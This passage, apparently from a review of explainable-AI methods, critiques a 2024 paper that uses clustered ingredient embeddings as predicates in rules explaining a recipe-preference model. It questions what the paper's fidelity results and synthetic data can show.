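Another way to get predicates from text is to sort whole texts into groups. *Explanation of Deep Learning Models via Logic Rules Enhanced by Embeddings Analysis* (Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi, 2024) does this for a system that predicts whether a person will like a recipe. Most of the system's inputs are table columns, such as calories and allergies, but the ingredients are text.

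The researchers turn each list of ingredients into an embedding, a vector that tends to lie close to the vectors of similar texts. A clustering program divides the vectors into clusters, and each recipe's cluster number goes into a new column of the data. A rule can then use the condition "the recipe belongs to cluster 3", with the cluster described by its most common ingredients. For four of the five kinds of embedding, the best number of clusters was between four and six, which the paper matches to taste profiles.

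The extracted rule sets had a fidelity of about 98% with these four embeddings. With the fifth, Doc2vec, the program found no clear clusters, and average fidelity was 87%. Contreras and colleagues connect this lower figure with the poor clustering, but it may instead come from a single failed run. The standard deviation over ten runs was 31 points, as expected if nine runs reached about 97% and one produced no usable rules. The average rule length and its variation are also consistent with one failed run.

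If so, the rules usually worked almost as well with meaningless clusters as with good ones. The two rules printed in the paper support this reading. They have 11 and 7 conditions, on diet, taste, allergens and nutrients, and no condition refers to a cluster. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that clusters make good predicates, since nearly all of it may come from the table columns.

The data are also synthetic. OpenAI's language models wrote the 7,000 recipes, and a program simulated 500 users and their preferences. Contreras and colleagues could therefore confirm that the rules include the factors built into the simulation, but real recipes and tastes would be less orderly. Extracting the rules again without the cluster column would show how much the ingredients add to the explanation.
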